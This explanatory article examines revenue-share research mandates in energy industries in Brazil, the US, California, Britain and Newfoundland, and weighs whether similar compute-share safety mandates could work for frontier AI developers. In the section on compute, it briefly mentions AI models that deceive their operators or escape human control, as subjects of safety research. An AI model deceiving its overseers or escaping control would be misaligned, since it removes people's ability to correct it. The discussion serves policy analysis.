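# Research spending mandates in energy industries and whether they would work for AI developers

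## What is a revenue-share research mandate?

A revenue-share research mandate is a legal or contractual duty on a company to spend a fixed percentage of its revenue on research or pay it into a research fund. The best-known examples are in energy industries. Brazil imposes the duty on electricity companies by statute and on oil companies by contract, and the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador has one for its offshore oil fields. Other governments have used similar measures. The United States charged for each unit of gas that pipelines carried, California has collected a fixed yearly sum through electricity bills, and Britain's regulator has let network companies collect extra money for research.

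Some researchers and campaigners now want the companies that build the most capable AI systems to spend a minimum share of their resources on making those systems safe. Energy mandates offer a decades-old precedent, but they developed under unusual conditions. The companies had regulated prices, exclusive rights and equipment they could not easily move. Whether the precedent applies to AI depends on how much the mandates relied on those conditions.

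### The duty and its neighbours

Every mandate of this kind has a base, the amount used to calculate what a company owes, and a rate, the percentage of that amount it owes. Brazil's electricity law, *Lei nº 9.991, de 24 de julho de 2000* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2000, updated text), uses net operating revenue as the base, which is roughly what a company earns after sales taxes and similar deductions. A distributor, the company that runs the local wires, must put at least 0.50% of that revenue into research and another 0.50% into helping customers use less electricity. On net revenue of 1 billion reais, the research part comes to 5 million. The distributor controls only 2 million, which it must spend on projects that meet the electricity regulator's rules. Another 2 million goes to a national science fund, and the last million pays for the energy ministry's planning studies.

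Because 60% of the money leaves the company, the duty starts to resemble a tax. But the law ties the money to research on electricity, whereas a treasury can spend a general tax on anything. The same statute also contains a levy whose main purpose was to fill a gap in public budgets. Until the end of 2012, distributors owed the National Treasury a further 0.30% of the same base, and the Treasury used the money to compensate states and municipalities for lost sales tax on fuel for generating electricity.

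A research tax credit, by contrast, lowers the tax bill of a company that chooses to do research. A company that does none simply doesn't get the credit. In Brazil, Article 7 of the electricity law bars companies from counting their mandated spending towards the tax incentives that Law 8,661 of 1993 offered for corporate research. Without this rule, companies could get a tax break for spending that the law already required.

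A voluntary pledge can also name a percentage. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the best-known example in AI. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to research on keeping superhuman AI under control. No statute or licence held OpenAI to that figure. The weakness of pledges has long been discussed in energy. *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997), a proposal from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate gas pipelines in the US, records the economist William Hogan's testimony that each contributor to shared research realises it will benefit whether or not it pays. If every contributor acts on this, nobody pays and the research does not happen.

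Britain's arrangement is a borderline case because it does not require companies to spend anything on research. The energy regulator, Ofgem, gives each network company an innovation allowance, which the company may recover from customers only if it spends the money on eligible research. According to Ofgem's *RIIO 3 Final Determinations overview* (2025), eight companies asked for £328.6 million for the price-control period that began in April 2026, and the regulator granted £258.5 million. Companies do not usually ask for a bigger burden than the state wants to impose, but these asked for more than Ofgem granted because their customers bear the cost.

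### Six energy cases

| Case | Payer | Base | Current or final rate | Who chooses the projects | Who finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, electricity law of 2000 | Grid companies and most generators | Net operating revenue | Distributors 0.50%; transmitters and generators 1% | Companies for 40% of the money, a national science fund for 40%, the energy ministry for 20% | Mostly electricity customers |
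| Brazil, research clause in oil contracts | Oil and gas producers | Gross revenue of the fields under the clause | 1% | Producers, under the oil regulator's rules | Mostly the producers, since world markets set the oil price |
| US, Gas Research Institute surcharge | Interstate gas pipelines | Volume of gas carried | 1.51 cents per thousand cubic feet in 1992; zero from 2005 | The institute, with FERC's yearly approval | Gas customers at first; partly pipeline owners once discounting spread |
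| California, research charge on electricity bills | Three large utilities | None: a fixed budget | $185 million a year, 2026–2030 | The state energy commission for about 80%, the utilities for the rest | Electricity customers |
| Britain, innovation allowance | Gas and electricity network companies | None now: a fixed sum for each company | £258.5 million in all, 2026–2031 | Companies, under Ofgem's rules | Network customers |
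| Newfoundland, offshore oil rules | Operators of offshore fields | Production revenue | Floating: the Canadian oil industry's average ratio of research spending to revenue | Operators, with the offshore board's approval | Mostly the operators |

Only the two Brazilian duties and the Newfoundland one are shares of revenue today. Britain's allowance used to be one too. In 2012 Ofgem set it at up to 0.7% of allowed revenue for the company that owns the high-voltage grid in England and Wales. The table includes the other cases because they were also meant to raise steady research money from an industry without ruining anyone in it.

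Rates, exemptions and the purpose of the money all change over time. The Congresso Nacional's original *Lei nº 9.991, de 24 de julho de 2000* (2000) gave research 0.75% of a distributor's revenue and energy efficiency 0.25%. The total is still 1%, but research's share has fallen by a third, to 0.5%. Generators that run only on wind, sun, biomass or small dams are exempt, but wind and solar projects that apply for a permit from January 2026 onwards must pay. IBP's *A cláusula de PD&I na indústria de petróleo e gás natural* (2024), a briefing from the Brazilian oil industry's association, gives the oil clause's rate as 1% of gross revenue, though under concession contracts only the most productive fields trigger it.

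The American surcharge was never a percentage. Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Washington Funding for Gas Research* (1992) put it at 1.51 cents per thousand cubic feet, enough to support a $200 million budget for the Gas Research Institute, a non-profit that planned research and hired laboratories and universities to do it. A household that used 100,000 cubic feet in a year would have paid about $1.51 if the whole charge was passed on to it. The charge declined under a 1998 settlement and had to end by 31 December 2004, as FERC's *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004) confirmed.

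California's charge is based on a fixed yearly budget rather than a percentage. *Decision Adopting Electric Program Investment Charge Strategic Objectives* (2026), from the state's utility regulator, the CPUC, sets that budget at $185 million and assigns $147.26 million of it to the California Energy Commission, a separate state agency. PG&E, one of the three utilities, has since asked for $8.342 million more to keep up with inflation. Its *Notice of Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Rate Change Request* (2026) estimates that the increase would add about two cents a month to a typical household's bill.

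### What counts as workable

In this comparison, a mandate is workable if officials can measure what companies owe, the companies pay it, and paying it does not drive them out of business. Brazil's oil rules illustrate the first condition. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Decreto nº 2.705, de 3 de agosto de 1998* (1998) defines a field's gross revenue as the volume that inspectors verify, multiplied by a reference price that the regulator sets, so a producer cannot reduce this figure by selling oil cheaply to its own subsidiary. As for the second condition, payments of the American gas surcharge could be traced in the accounts because FERC told pipelines to book the surcharge as revenue and immediately record a matching debt to the institute.

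Meeting these three conditions does not in itself make the research good. The California programme meets them all and has spent more than $2 billion of customers' money, yet evaluators in 2024 could not answer all of the regulator's questions because too much project data was missing. The CPUC has ordered another evaluation for 2028. More encouragingly, the California Energy Commission's *2026–2030 Electric Program Investment Charge Proposed Investment Plan* (2026) counts $19.8 billion of private investment that followed $1.5 billion of programme money, though the programme did not necessarily cause that investment. The quality of research depends on who picks the projects and how well they pick, which are hard problems that arise only once there is money to spend.

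### Four features to test

The energy mandates had help from their surroundings, and four features of those surroundings look most likely to have mattered.

Pass-through is the part of a cost that ends up in the price customers pay. Many energy companies sell at a regulated tariff, a price or revenue limit that a regulator sets so that the company can recover its approved costs and earn a return on capital. If research is an approved cost, customers pay for it and the company loses nothing. FERC wrote that in the early years of the gas surcharge, pipelines "simply acted as conduits for funds from customers". AI developers, by contrast, set their own prices and compete with rivals that do the same.

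A concession is a state's grant of an exclusive or limited right, such as running a grid or producing from an oil field, on conditions set in a contract. A company that wants to produce the oil accepts the 1% research requirement as one of those conditions. AI developers hold no comparable grant, so a government that wanted the same bargain would first have to find something to offer them.

The payers also answered to a single jurisdiction, at least for the activity the mandate covered. A grid serves the area where it is built, and a company cannot move an oil field to a country with a lower rate. AI developers sell the same model in many countries and can choose where to put much of their hardware.

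Finally, regulators could observe the base. Gas is metered by the cubic foot, and a grid company's revenue comes from tariffs the regulator approved. An AI developer's revenue also appears in its accounts, but it may indicate little about how much dangerous or useful work the company does.

These features can be tested one at a time because no two of them always occurred together. Brazil's mandate persists even though its oil producers sell at a world price and cannot add the research cost to it. The American gas surcharge had a fully observable base to the end, but it came under strain once competition forced pipelines to discount and they could no longer always pass the cost on.

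### Compute and its uses inside an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by having it work through vast quantities of text and practice tasks. Inference means running the trained model to answer questions, write code or do other work. Both need large numbers of specialised chips. Compute is the computing work those chips do, measured in operations, chip-hours or money.

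AI developers' computing work can be divided by purpose, as well as into training and inference. Capability research aims to make models more capable, and includes the big training runs and the experiments that lead up to them. Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause harm or escape human control. Both kinds of research can involve training and inference. A team testing whether a model will deceive its operators may train several versions of it and run each one thousands of times, and a team trying to make a model better at programming may do much the same. Gan notes that a cloud provider can tell training from inference, but telling safety research from capability research is harder.

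All of these uses draw on one stock of chips. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a developer that divides its compute among capability research (a share *x*), safety research (*s*) and serving customers (*i*), under the constraint

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1.

Gan's starting allocation is 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. These are round numbers for a scenario, not measurements, but he does cite one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. He also quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand for it has historically exceeded supply.

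The energy comparison fits less well here. A Brazilian distributor can pay a university to study batteries without cutting customers' electricity, but an AI developer with no spare chips can move some to safety research only by giving customers less service or delaying its next model. The loss need not be proportional to the compute moved. In Gan's scenario, the pace of capability research varies with the square root of the compute used for it, other things equal, so halving that compute reduces the pace to about 71% of what it was. Because the scenario's stock of chips doubles every six months, a constant 5% share for safety provides twice as much compute half a year later.

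The case for a legal minimum starts from incentives. A developer that releases a stronger model sooner collects the revenue itself, while much of the harm from a model that escapes control would fall on people outside the company. Competition makes this worse, since a developer that diverts chips to safety may fall behind one that does not. These incentives have led to proposals for a minimum, including a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Another argument is that safety work protects more when it is done early, because the knowledge it produces lowers the danger at every later stage. Gan estimates the effect in a scenario where catastrophe has a 75% probability if development runs at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, cuts the probability to 51%, and customers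 lose about two months' worth of services. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both starting figures are assumptions, and the size of the reduction depends on how productive safety research turns out to be, which nobody knows yet.

Some objections hold even on Gan's own terms. If the safety compute comes out of capability research, development slows, and the world spends longer with each generation of imperfectly controlled models. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so a larger safety share may speed up the development it was meant to make safer. The percentages that have been proposed or adopted also refer to different quantities. OpenAI pledged a fifth of its secured compute, Bengio and colleagues asked for a third of research budgets, and Brazil takes 1% of an oil field's revenue. Without a developer's internal accounts, nobody can convert one of these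 into another or say which would fund the most safety research.

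## How does a regulated tariff pass the cost of research to customers?

A company that runs an electricity grid usually has no competitor in its area, and a regulator sets its tariff. The regulator first estimates how much an efficient company would need to collect from customers in a year. That estimate includes the cost of research the regulator approves, along with costs such as cables and repairs.

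### The required-revenue formula

The standard calculation is

*RR* = *O* + *D* + *T* + (*r* × *K*).

*RR* is the required revenue, the amount the company may collect in a year. *O* stands for operating costs, such as wages, repairs and the electricity that a distributor buys for its customers. *D* is depreciation, the yearly share of what the company paid for its equipment. *T* is taxes. *K* is the asset base, the investment that customers have not yet paid back, and *r* is the rate of return that the regulator allows on it. The product *r* × *K* covers interest to lenders and profit to shareholders.

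Research usually counts as an operating cost. If the company spends 100 million on research this year, *O* and *RR* both rise by 100 million, and *r* × *K* does not change. The company recovers what it spent on the research but makes no profit on it.

A regulator could instead treat research as an investment and add it to *K*. Customers would then repay the 100 million over several years, plus a return on the unpaid balance. Over ten years, with an 8% return, they would pay 18 million in the first year and 144 million in all. Regulators have good reason to be wary of this approach, because the company would earn more by spending more. According to Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), one British network company wanted to recover the cost of large innovation projects through its asset base. Ofgem decided to keep recovering it through charges for using the network.

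When a company must spend a percentage of its revenue on research, that revenue includes the money it collects to cover the duty. If all other costs come to *C* and the duty is a fraction *d* of revenue, the revenue requirement is *RR* = *C* + (*d* × *RR*), which gives *RR* = *C* / (1 − *d*). A 1% duty therefore raises the revenue requirement by about 1.01%.

### How Brazil divides a distributor's costs

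ANEEL, Brazil's electricity regulator, calculates a distributor's required revenue by adding two groups of costs. Parcela A ("portion A") covers the electricity the distributor buys, the use of other companies' lines, bills that customers never pay, and sector charges, which fund national electricity programmes. Parcela B covers the distributor's own operating and capital costs, at the level ANEEL considers efficient.

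Fernandes, Macedo and Rodrigues (2022) describe Parcela A as the costs outside the distributor's control, which tariffs cover in full, and Parcela B as the costs that managers can influence. The distributor therefore neither gains nor loses on Parcela A. On Parcela B, it keeps the difference until the next full review if it runs its network for less than ANEEL's estimate, and bears the loss if it spends more.

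ANEEL includes the research obligation among the sector charges in Parcela A. In one tariff calculation, for a distributor with revenue of about 1.9 billion reais, ANEEL entered 18.9 million for research and energy efficiency, up from 15.3 million in the previous calculation. That is 1.0% of revenue, the share the law requires for the two purposes combined, so customers were covering the whole obligation.

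ANEEL repeats the calculation every year, starting with the revenue that the existing tariffs would bring in. For a distributor in the state of Sergipe, ANEEL's *Nota Técnica 87* applied the previous tariffs to sales from April 2024 to March 2025, which gave 1.77 billion reais. ANEEL then updates Parcela A item by item and raises Parcela B by inflation minus an "X factor", a deduction that gives customers part of the distributor's productivity gains. Every few years, a full review recalculates Parcela B from the distributor's actual assets and costs. ANEEL (2026) did this for a distributor in Minas Gerais and Rio de Janeiro after a public consultation and a hearing. The X factor applies only to Parcela B, so it does not push the research charge down each year.

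Some of the forecasts turn out wrong, and ANEEL corrects for the errors through "financial components", which are temporary additions to or deductions from the next year's tariffs. Suppose tariffs were meant to cover 100 million reais of Parcela A costs, but the actual costs were 103 million. ANEEL would add the missing 3 million to the next year's tariffs and remove the addition once customers had paid it. If the costs were 97 million, customers would get 3 million back.

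These yearly changes can be large enough that a research duty of 1% is hard to notice beside them. In an adjustment for one distributor, ANEEL (2023) combined new Parcela A and B costs with financial components and raised tariffs by 10.65% on average, and by 11.58% for customers on low-voltage lines, such as households.

### One distributor and one household

A hypothetical distributor needs 9.9 billion reais a year before any research duty. Operating costs, including everything in Parcela A, are 8.3 billion, depreciation is 0.5 billion and taxes are 0.3 billion. The remaining 0.8 billion is an 8% return on an asset base of 10 billion.

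Now the government imposes a duty of 1% of net revenue. Required revenue rises from 9.9 billion to 10 billion (9.9 billion divided by 0.99), of which 100 million goes to the duty. Tariffs rise by 1.01%. If they rise equally for everyone, and sales taxes rise in proportion, a household that paid 200 reais a month now pays 202.02, about 24 reais more a year. Under Brazil's current split, half of the increase is for research and half for energy efficiency. The company collects and pays out an extra 100 million, so its return is still 800 million.

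The table compares this result with two alternatives. In one, the regulator lets the company recover 90% of the cost, as in Britain. In the other, it refuses to adjust the tariff.

| Treatment of the duty | Duty, reais a year | Household's monthly bill, reais | Company's return, reais a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 0 | 200.00 | 800 million |
| Customers cover all of it | 100 million | 202.02 | 800 million |
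| Customers cover 90% | 100 million | 201.82 | 790 million |
| Customers cover none of it | 99 million | 200.00 | 701 million |

Without a tariff adjustment, a duty of 1% of revenue reduces the company's return by about 12%, before any saving on income tax. The reduction is much larger than 1% because a distributor passes most of its revenue on to generators, transmission companies and the state.

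Even with full pass-through, the distributor can still lose money, because higher prices may lead customers to use less electricity and its own costs fall very little when they do. If Parcela B is 2.5 billion reais and sales drop by 0.2%, the distributor loses about 5 million reais a year until the next full review, which is small compared with a research duty of 100 million.

The example is close to the size of a real company. ANEEL's *Reajuste Tarifário Anual de 2026 da Light Serviços de Eletricidade S.A* (2026) concerns the distributor in the city of Rio de Janeiro, which bills about 13.28 billion reais a year to 3.96 million customers. One per cent of that is 133 million, or about 34 reais a year for each customer, averaged over homes, shops and factories. (The legal base is net revenue, which may differ from the billing figure, so this is only a rough guide.)

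### Generators have no tariff to adjust

Most Brazilian generators also owe 1% of their net revenue for research, but ANEEL does not calculate a required revenue for a typical plant. The owner sells electricity under long-term contracts it wins at auction or at prices it negotiates with large customers. No official adds the cost of research to those prices afterwards.

A plant that sells power at 300 reais per megawatt-hour owes 3 reais for research on each one. If its owner signed a long-term contract before the duty existed, the price is already fixed and the 3 reais come out of profit. An owner that bids after the duty takes effect can ask for 303.03 reais and be no worse off, but it may then lose the auction to a wind or solar farm that the law exempts. Whether a generator recovers the money depends on the market, whereas ANEEL includes the cost when it calculates a distributor's tariff.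 AI developers are in much the same position as the generator.

### A tax outside the public budget

For households, the research charge works like a small sales tax on electricity. The state decides what the money is for, customers must pay, and much of the spending never appears in the government's accounts. The legal scholar Richard Posner named this kind of arrangement in *Taxation by Regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation was partly a way of taxing and spending, and compared it with other methods of public finance. Economists of the time tended to assume that regulation existed either to imitate competition or to shield companies from it. Posner thought neither purpose explained why regulated companies so often used profits from some services to fund unprofitable ones, sometimes indefinitely.

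By that standard, a research charge has two faults. First, it takes a larger share of income from poorer people. A person who earns 2,000 reais a month and spends 200 on electricity pays about 0.1% of income toward the duty in the example, while someone who earns 20,000 and spends 400 pays 0.02%. An income tax could raise the same sum more fairly. Second, the charge funds research outside the yearly budget, in which governments weigh research against schools and hospitals.

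Defenders can reasonably reply that Brazil's Congress passed the duty as an ordinary law, so it avoids the annual budget but not the legislature. Electricity customers also stand to gain from research that makes the grid cheaper or more reliable, so it seems fair that they pay for it. That argument is stronger for research into finding faults in power lines than for the energy ministry's planning studies, which receive a fifth of the research money and serve the whole country. Defenders can also argue that research takes years and needs steady funding, which a treasury may cut whenever money is short.

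In Brazil the funding was less steady than this defence requires. In 2020 the government issued Provisional Measure 998, which became Law 14,120 in 2021. The measure redirected money that companies had not used for research and efficiency projects to the Conta de Desenvolvimento Energético (CDE), a fund that pays for electricity subsidies (ANEEL, 2025). Customers finance much of the CDE through another charge on their bills, so each real redirected from research was one less that the fund needed to collect from them.

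In the tariff calculation with 18.9 million reais for research and efficiency, the distributor's main CDE charge rose from 73.0 million to 112.8 million. The research and efficiency money would have covered nearly half of that increase, which makes diverting it attractive. Because customers pay for the research, a government can present the diversion as giving them their own money back, which would be harder if shareholders had borne the cost. Congress has since amended the research law again, through the Ministério de Minas e Energia's *Lei nº 15.269, de 24 de novembro de 2025* (2025), a broad electricity law whose stated aims include keeping tariffs low.

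### Why Britain leaves a tenth uncovered

Another weakness of full pass-through is that it gives the distributor no financial reason to choose research projects well. In the worked example, the company's return is 800 million reais whether the research produces a cheaper transformer or nothing useful. ANEEL treats the duty as a cost the distributor cannot control. The distributor cannot control the amount, but it does choose the projects for 40% of the research money.

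British critics raised this problem when Ofgem consulted on the price control that began in 2021. Academics who had reviewed projects under the innovation allowance told Ofgem that "innovation of poor quality was being carried out by certain gas networks". They said the main aim of this innovation was political influence. The gas networks had an interest in the results, since a switch to electric heating would shrink their business.

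Energy suppliers argued instead that network companies should pay for innovation themselves, as companies in other industries do. A British network company that spends less than its general allowance keeps part of the saving. If customers fund the research that makes the saving possible, they pay once for the project and again when the company keeps its share of the saving.

Ofgem partly agreed. It said that companies should finance innovation that soon pays for itself, and that customers should not pay twice. But it thought companies had too little reason to fund work that pays off after a price control ends, or that mainly helps other companies or vulnerable customers. So it kept the allowance but narrowed its purpose. It also stopped giving companies automatic allowances linked to their revenue, because it feared that these led to duplicated, uncoordinated projects. Instead, each company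 had to explain in its business plan how much it needed and why. Britain thus dropped the revenue share but still let companies pass the cost on to customers, which suggests that the fixed percentage was less useful than the pass-through.

Ofgem's *RIIO-3 NIA Governance Document* (2026) sets out the current terms. Since 1 April 2026, gas networks and electricity transmission companies have been able to recover 90% of what they spend on eligible projects, up to the limit in their licences. They must find the other 10% elsewhere, for example from shareholders, outside partners or their general spending allowance. If several companies share a project, each recovers 90% of its own part. The National Energy System Operator, the publicly owned body that plans and balances the system, recovers all of its spending because, according to Ofgem, it is funded differently. These terms run until March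 2031 for the gas and transmission companies, and local electricity distributors move onto them in April 2028.

Ofgem explains the purpose of the company's contribution most clearly in its rules for a separate fund of about £500 million, for which companies compete by proposing larger and riskier projects. Under the *Strategic Innovation Fund (SIF) Governance Document* (2026), the default contribution is again 10%, and the lead company should pay it from private funds. Ofgem can reduce it to 5% or nothing for a risky project that mainly benefits consumers. It can ask for more if the technology is already established and the company or its partners expect a clear financial return. The company is therefore paying for the benefit it will keep. The contribution also gives managers a reason to turn down a project they think is worthless, since the company would bear part of the loss.

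How much the company loses depends on where its 10% contribution comes from. On a £1 million project, shareholders pay £100,000 if they fund the contribution. If the company draws on its general allowance instead, it shares the cost with customers, just as it shares any saving or overspend. For the price control that began in 2021, Ofgem proposed that companies bear between 15% and 50% of such differences. At those rates the company would lose only £15,000 to £50,000, or 1.5% to 5% of the project's cost, which is a weak incentive for a company that spends hundreds of millions a year.

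Ofgem therefore also reviews the projects. Before starting a project under the allowance, a company must publish an assessment explaining what is new about it, how customers could benefit and what other networks could learn. The company must also show that the project does not repeat earlier work and say why it cannot pay for the work from its ordinary budget. Ofgem has ten working days to raise questions, and if it does, the company cannot begin until Ofgem is satisfied with the answers. If the project brings the company a direct financial benefit, the company has to subtract the estimated value from what it charges customers. Ofgem can demand an independent audit at any time and can refuse to let the company recover money it spent outside the rules. The competitive fund has a stricter process, in which outside experts assess each application and Ofgem decides on funding again at each phase.

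Ofgem has controlled both how much networks receive for research and which subjects they can spend it on. Ofgem's *RIIO-ED2 Network Innovation Allowance (NIA)* (2025) dealt with electricity distributors' requests for extra money for the last two years of their current price control. Ofgem wanted each distributor to have at least enough to keep spending at its third-year rate. NPg received all of the £6.3 million it requested, while NGED received none of the £11.95 million it requested. For the gas networks, Ofgem has excluded hydrogen heating and the blending of hydrogen into the gas supply from the new allowance, because it judged the future of gas too uncertain for customers to bear more of that cost. Eight respondents objected, partly because they thought the decision would stop research that future policy needed.

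Defenders of the spending can point to large possible gains. In 2019 Ofgem cited the consultancy Pöyry's evaluation of an earlier fund for low-carbon networks, which had cost about £300 million. Pöyry estimated financial benefits of £4.8 billion to £8.1 billion by 2030 if companies adopted every successful solution nationwide.

That assumption looks optimistic. *Making Innovation Count*, by the British consumer organisation Citizens Advice, examined 75 projects under the allowance and the competitive fund. Almost all of those under the allowance had clear aims, but over 60% of the completed ones gave vague or incomplete next steps, and only 40% broke down their costs or sources of funding. Only a third of those completed recently included the required statement of net benefits. These are reporting failures, and some of the research may still have been good, but a regulator can hardly judge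 spending that is poorly documented. The companies reported this poorly even though they were already paying part of the cost.

Ofgem has promised closer oversight and better reporting under the 2026 terms. Almost all of the 23 organisations that responded, including every network company, warned it not to slow innovation with more administration.

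## What happened to energy research funding when competition arrived?

A regulator can add the cost of research to a tariff, but the company recovers that cost only if customers pay the tariff in full. From the late 1980s, many US gas customers could demand a discount, and in the 1990s US electricity companies also began preparing for competition. Research funding fell in both industries.

The two declines are an imperfect test of whether the money had depended on monopoly, because no company in either industry had to put a fixed share of its revenue into research. Pipelines collected a surcharge for the Gas Research Institute, which they had joined voluntarily. Electricity companies mostly set their own research budgets, under some pressure from state regulators, who decided whether customers would cover the cost.

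### A surcharge on top of a capped price

The Gas Research Institute grew out of the gas shortages of the 1970s. Until then individual companies had done most of the industry's research, and FERC, the federal pipeline regulator, found it hard to judge their projects one by one. It offered to approve whole programmes in advance if companies ran them jointly. The industry set up the institute in 1976. FERC approved the institute's first programme in 1978 and wanted the cost spread "as evenly as possible and over the broadest possible base".

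FERC approved a new budget each year, and each member pipeline owed a portion of it whether or not it collected that amount from customers. To raise the money, pipelines added the same surcharge to every unit of gas they carried. The surcharge came on top of FERC's cap on their rates, so a pipeline whose customers paid the full rate neither gained nor lost.

Some customers objected to the research itself. In 1981 an appeals court let FERC charge them for research on furnaces and water heaters, reasoning that saving gas stretches supplies and keeps rates down. In 1989 the same court told FERC to consider whether the research would benefit the kinds of customers paying for it. Neither ruling threatened how the institute collected its money, and by 1992 a surcharge of about 1.5 cents per thousand cubic feet supported a budget of $200 million.

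### How a discount shifts the cost

In 1992, some pipelines were balking at the surcharge, according to *Funding for Gas Research* (Crow, 1992). FERC had already let United drop it to compete with gas sold within a single state. In February, ANR asked to do the same. It praised the institute's work but said that competition had forced it to discount its rates. Pipelines in this position argued that gas consumers were meant to pay the surcharge, but that the pipelines' stockholders were now paying it.

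Competition could shift the cost of the research surcharge from customers to a pipeline's shareholders. Suppose FERC lets a pipeline charge up to 50 cents for carrying a thousand cubic feet of gas, plus a research surcharge of 1.5 cents. A customer with no alternative pays 51.5 cents, of which the pipeline keeps 50. A factory that can burn oil instead will pay no more than 45 cents in total. The pipeline accepts 45 cents, still owes the institute 1.5, and keeps 43.5. Without the surcharge it would have kept all 45, so its shareholders pay for the research, at $150,000 a year if the factory takes 10 billion cubic feet.

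FERC changed the rule for 1993 so that a pipeline could treat a discount as coming out of the surcharge first and owe the institute only what was left of the surcharge. The table compares the two rules, in cents per thousand cubic feet.

| Price the customer pays | Old rule: institute receives | Old rule: pipeline keeps | 1993 rule: institute receives | 1993 rule: pipeline keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
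| 51.5 (no discount) | 1.5 | 50.0 | 1.5 | 50.0 |
| 51.0 | 1.5 | 49.5 | 1.0 | 50.0 |
| 45.0 | 1.5 | 43.5 | 0 | 45.0 |

In the example, the pipeline loses money under the old rule because oil carries no research charge. If the factory's only alternative were another pipeline that owed the same 1.5 cents, both pipelines could raise their prices to cover it. The surcharge was therefore most vulnerable where a rival fuel, an in-state supplier or a pipeline outside the institute could sell without it. The problem grew worse when ANR and United resigned from the institute at the start of 1993, because any member that competed with them then had a rival that did not owe the charge.

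### Captive customers make up the difference

The 1993 rule protected shareholders but left the institute with an expected shortfall of $43 million, which other customers had to cover. If customers stop paying the charge on a quarter of the gas, the charge on the rest must rise from 1.5 cents to 2 cents to raise the same sum.

FERC approved a plan to raise 75% of the 1993 budget from the old surcharge and the rest from a new charge on customers who reserve space in a pipeline. These customers include the local companies that supply homes. They need guaranteed delivery and can rarely threaten to go elsewhere. For 1994 and 1995, the reservation charge was meant to supply about half the money, although small customers paid a flat 2 cents per unit instead.

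State agencies representing households in California and Ohio argued in court that nobody had proved shareholders were paying the surcharge, that the threat of mass resignations by pipelines was speculative, and that the new charges discriminated against captive customers, who could not bargain. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them in *Public Utilities Commission of the State of California v. FERC* (1994). The judges thought it hardly mattered who had borne the cost. Two pipelines had already resigned and others were threatening to follow, so FERC could reasonably conclude that captive customers would be better off paying more than losing the research.

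One utility had submitted a study predicting that homes and small businesses would pay 85% of the institute's budget. FERC rejected the figure because the study assumed that industrial customers would pay no reservation charge, but it accepted that some of the cost would shift to captive customers. The arrangement kept the institute running, and the customers with the fewest alternatives were charged the most.

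### The end of the surcharge

Discounting kept spreading, and by 1997 the institute itself said it could not rely on this arrangement for long. At a hearing that March, the American Gas Association, which represents local gas companies, asked FERC to choose between a mandatory charge that pipelines could not discount and a fully voluntary subscription, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC asked to solve GRI funding woes* (1997).

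FERC proposed the mandatory charge for what it called core research, such as work on safety, the environment and basic science. The institute had identified about $90 million of such projects. Every interstate pipeline would have had to collect the charge, including those outside the institute, and customers could not have negotiated it away. The remaining research, which mainly helped particular companies or industries, would have depended on voluntary payments.

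This design would have ended the advantage of leaving the institute, because pipelines could no longer have undercut one another by avoiding the charge. The institute's income would have depended only on how much gas they carried. Pipelines would still have had to compete with oil. In the example above, a pipeline that had to collect 1.5 cents from the factory would still have had to cut its own rate to 43.5 cents to keep the sale.

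Opposition to the proposal led instead to the 1998 settlement, which gave the institute seven years to find other funding. Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998) reported that the industry would provide $164 million in 1998, $132 million in 1999 and $98 million in 2000. From 2001 it would pay only for core research, up to $70 million in the first year and $60 million in each of the next three. Pipelines could still discount the surcharge throughout.

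The institute merged in practice with another gas research body in 2000 to form the Gas Technology Institute. In 2004, with the surcharge about to end, the new organisation asked FERC for $48 million a year for five more years. The surcharge would have been 0.56 cents per unit, about a third of its 1992 level. *GTI debates* (Lorenzetti, 2004) reported that the American Gas Association and the federal Department of Transportation supported the request. The association estimated that it would cost each household 67 cents a year. Gas producers, industrial users and the national association of state consumer advocates opposed the request.

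FERC refused, mainly because the 1998 settlement bound the institute's successor and barred any further compulsory surcharge. It also doubted that a surcharge was necessary, because the Gas Technology Institute was already raising about $42 million a year from other sources and pipelines could still ask to recover research costs through their own rates. FERC added that leaving research to the market would serve consumers better than the yearly disputes over the surcharge had.

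A compulsory charge makes everyone contribute, so the opposition is hard to explain as companies hoping that others would pay. Customers who valued the research at more than their share of the cost had good reason to support the charge, yet many large customers opposed it. They may have underrated benefits that would take years to appear, or they may have been right that the programme was no longer worth the money. Some pipelines had already questioned in 1992 whether the institute was spending its budget efficiently.

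### Electricity companies cut research before they had competitors

Electricity companies had no equivalent of the gas surcharge, and they could cut research without a rule change. Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, found that utilities reduced their spending on electricity research by about 33% between 1993 and 1996, from an implied level of roughly $710 million to $476 million (Rezendes, 1998, *Electric Utility Restructuring*).

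The auditors also contacted research managers at 80 companies. Of these, 38 managers predicted further cuts and only 2 predicted increases. The managers said they were cutting research mainly because their companies were reducing costs wherever they could before competition arrived. Companies were reacting to competition they expected. FERC did not order utilities to open their transmission lines to competing power producers until April 1996, and customers in most states still had no choice of supplier.

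Federal spending on electricity research also fell, by about 30% between 1995 and 1998, as Congress tried to reduce the budget. Federal spending had risen by 15% in the previous two years, while utilities were already cutting theirs. The federal cuts make it harder to say what caused the overall decline in electricity research, but they do not explain why utilities were spending less.

The utilities' research spending was modest even when they were monopolies. In 1994 it averaged about 0.3% of revenue, less than the 0.5% that Brazil now requires of its distributors.

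The cuts fell heavily on joint research. Utilities did this mainly through the Electric Power Research Institute, which they founded in 1972 and which relied on members' contributions. These contributions fell from $424 million in 1994 to $300 million in 1996. Of the 80 companies the auditors contacted, 12 left the institute and most of the others paid less. Utilities increasingly preferred projects that would soon lower their own costs and whose results they could keep to themselves.

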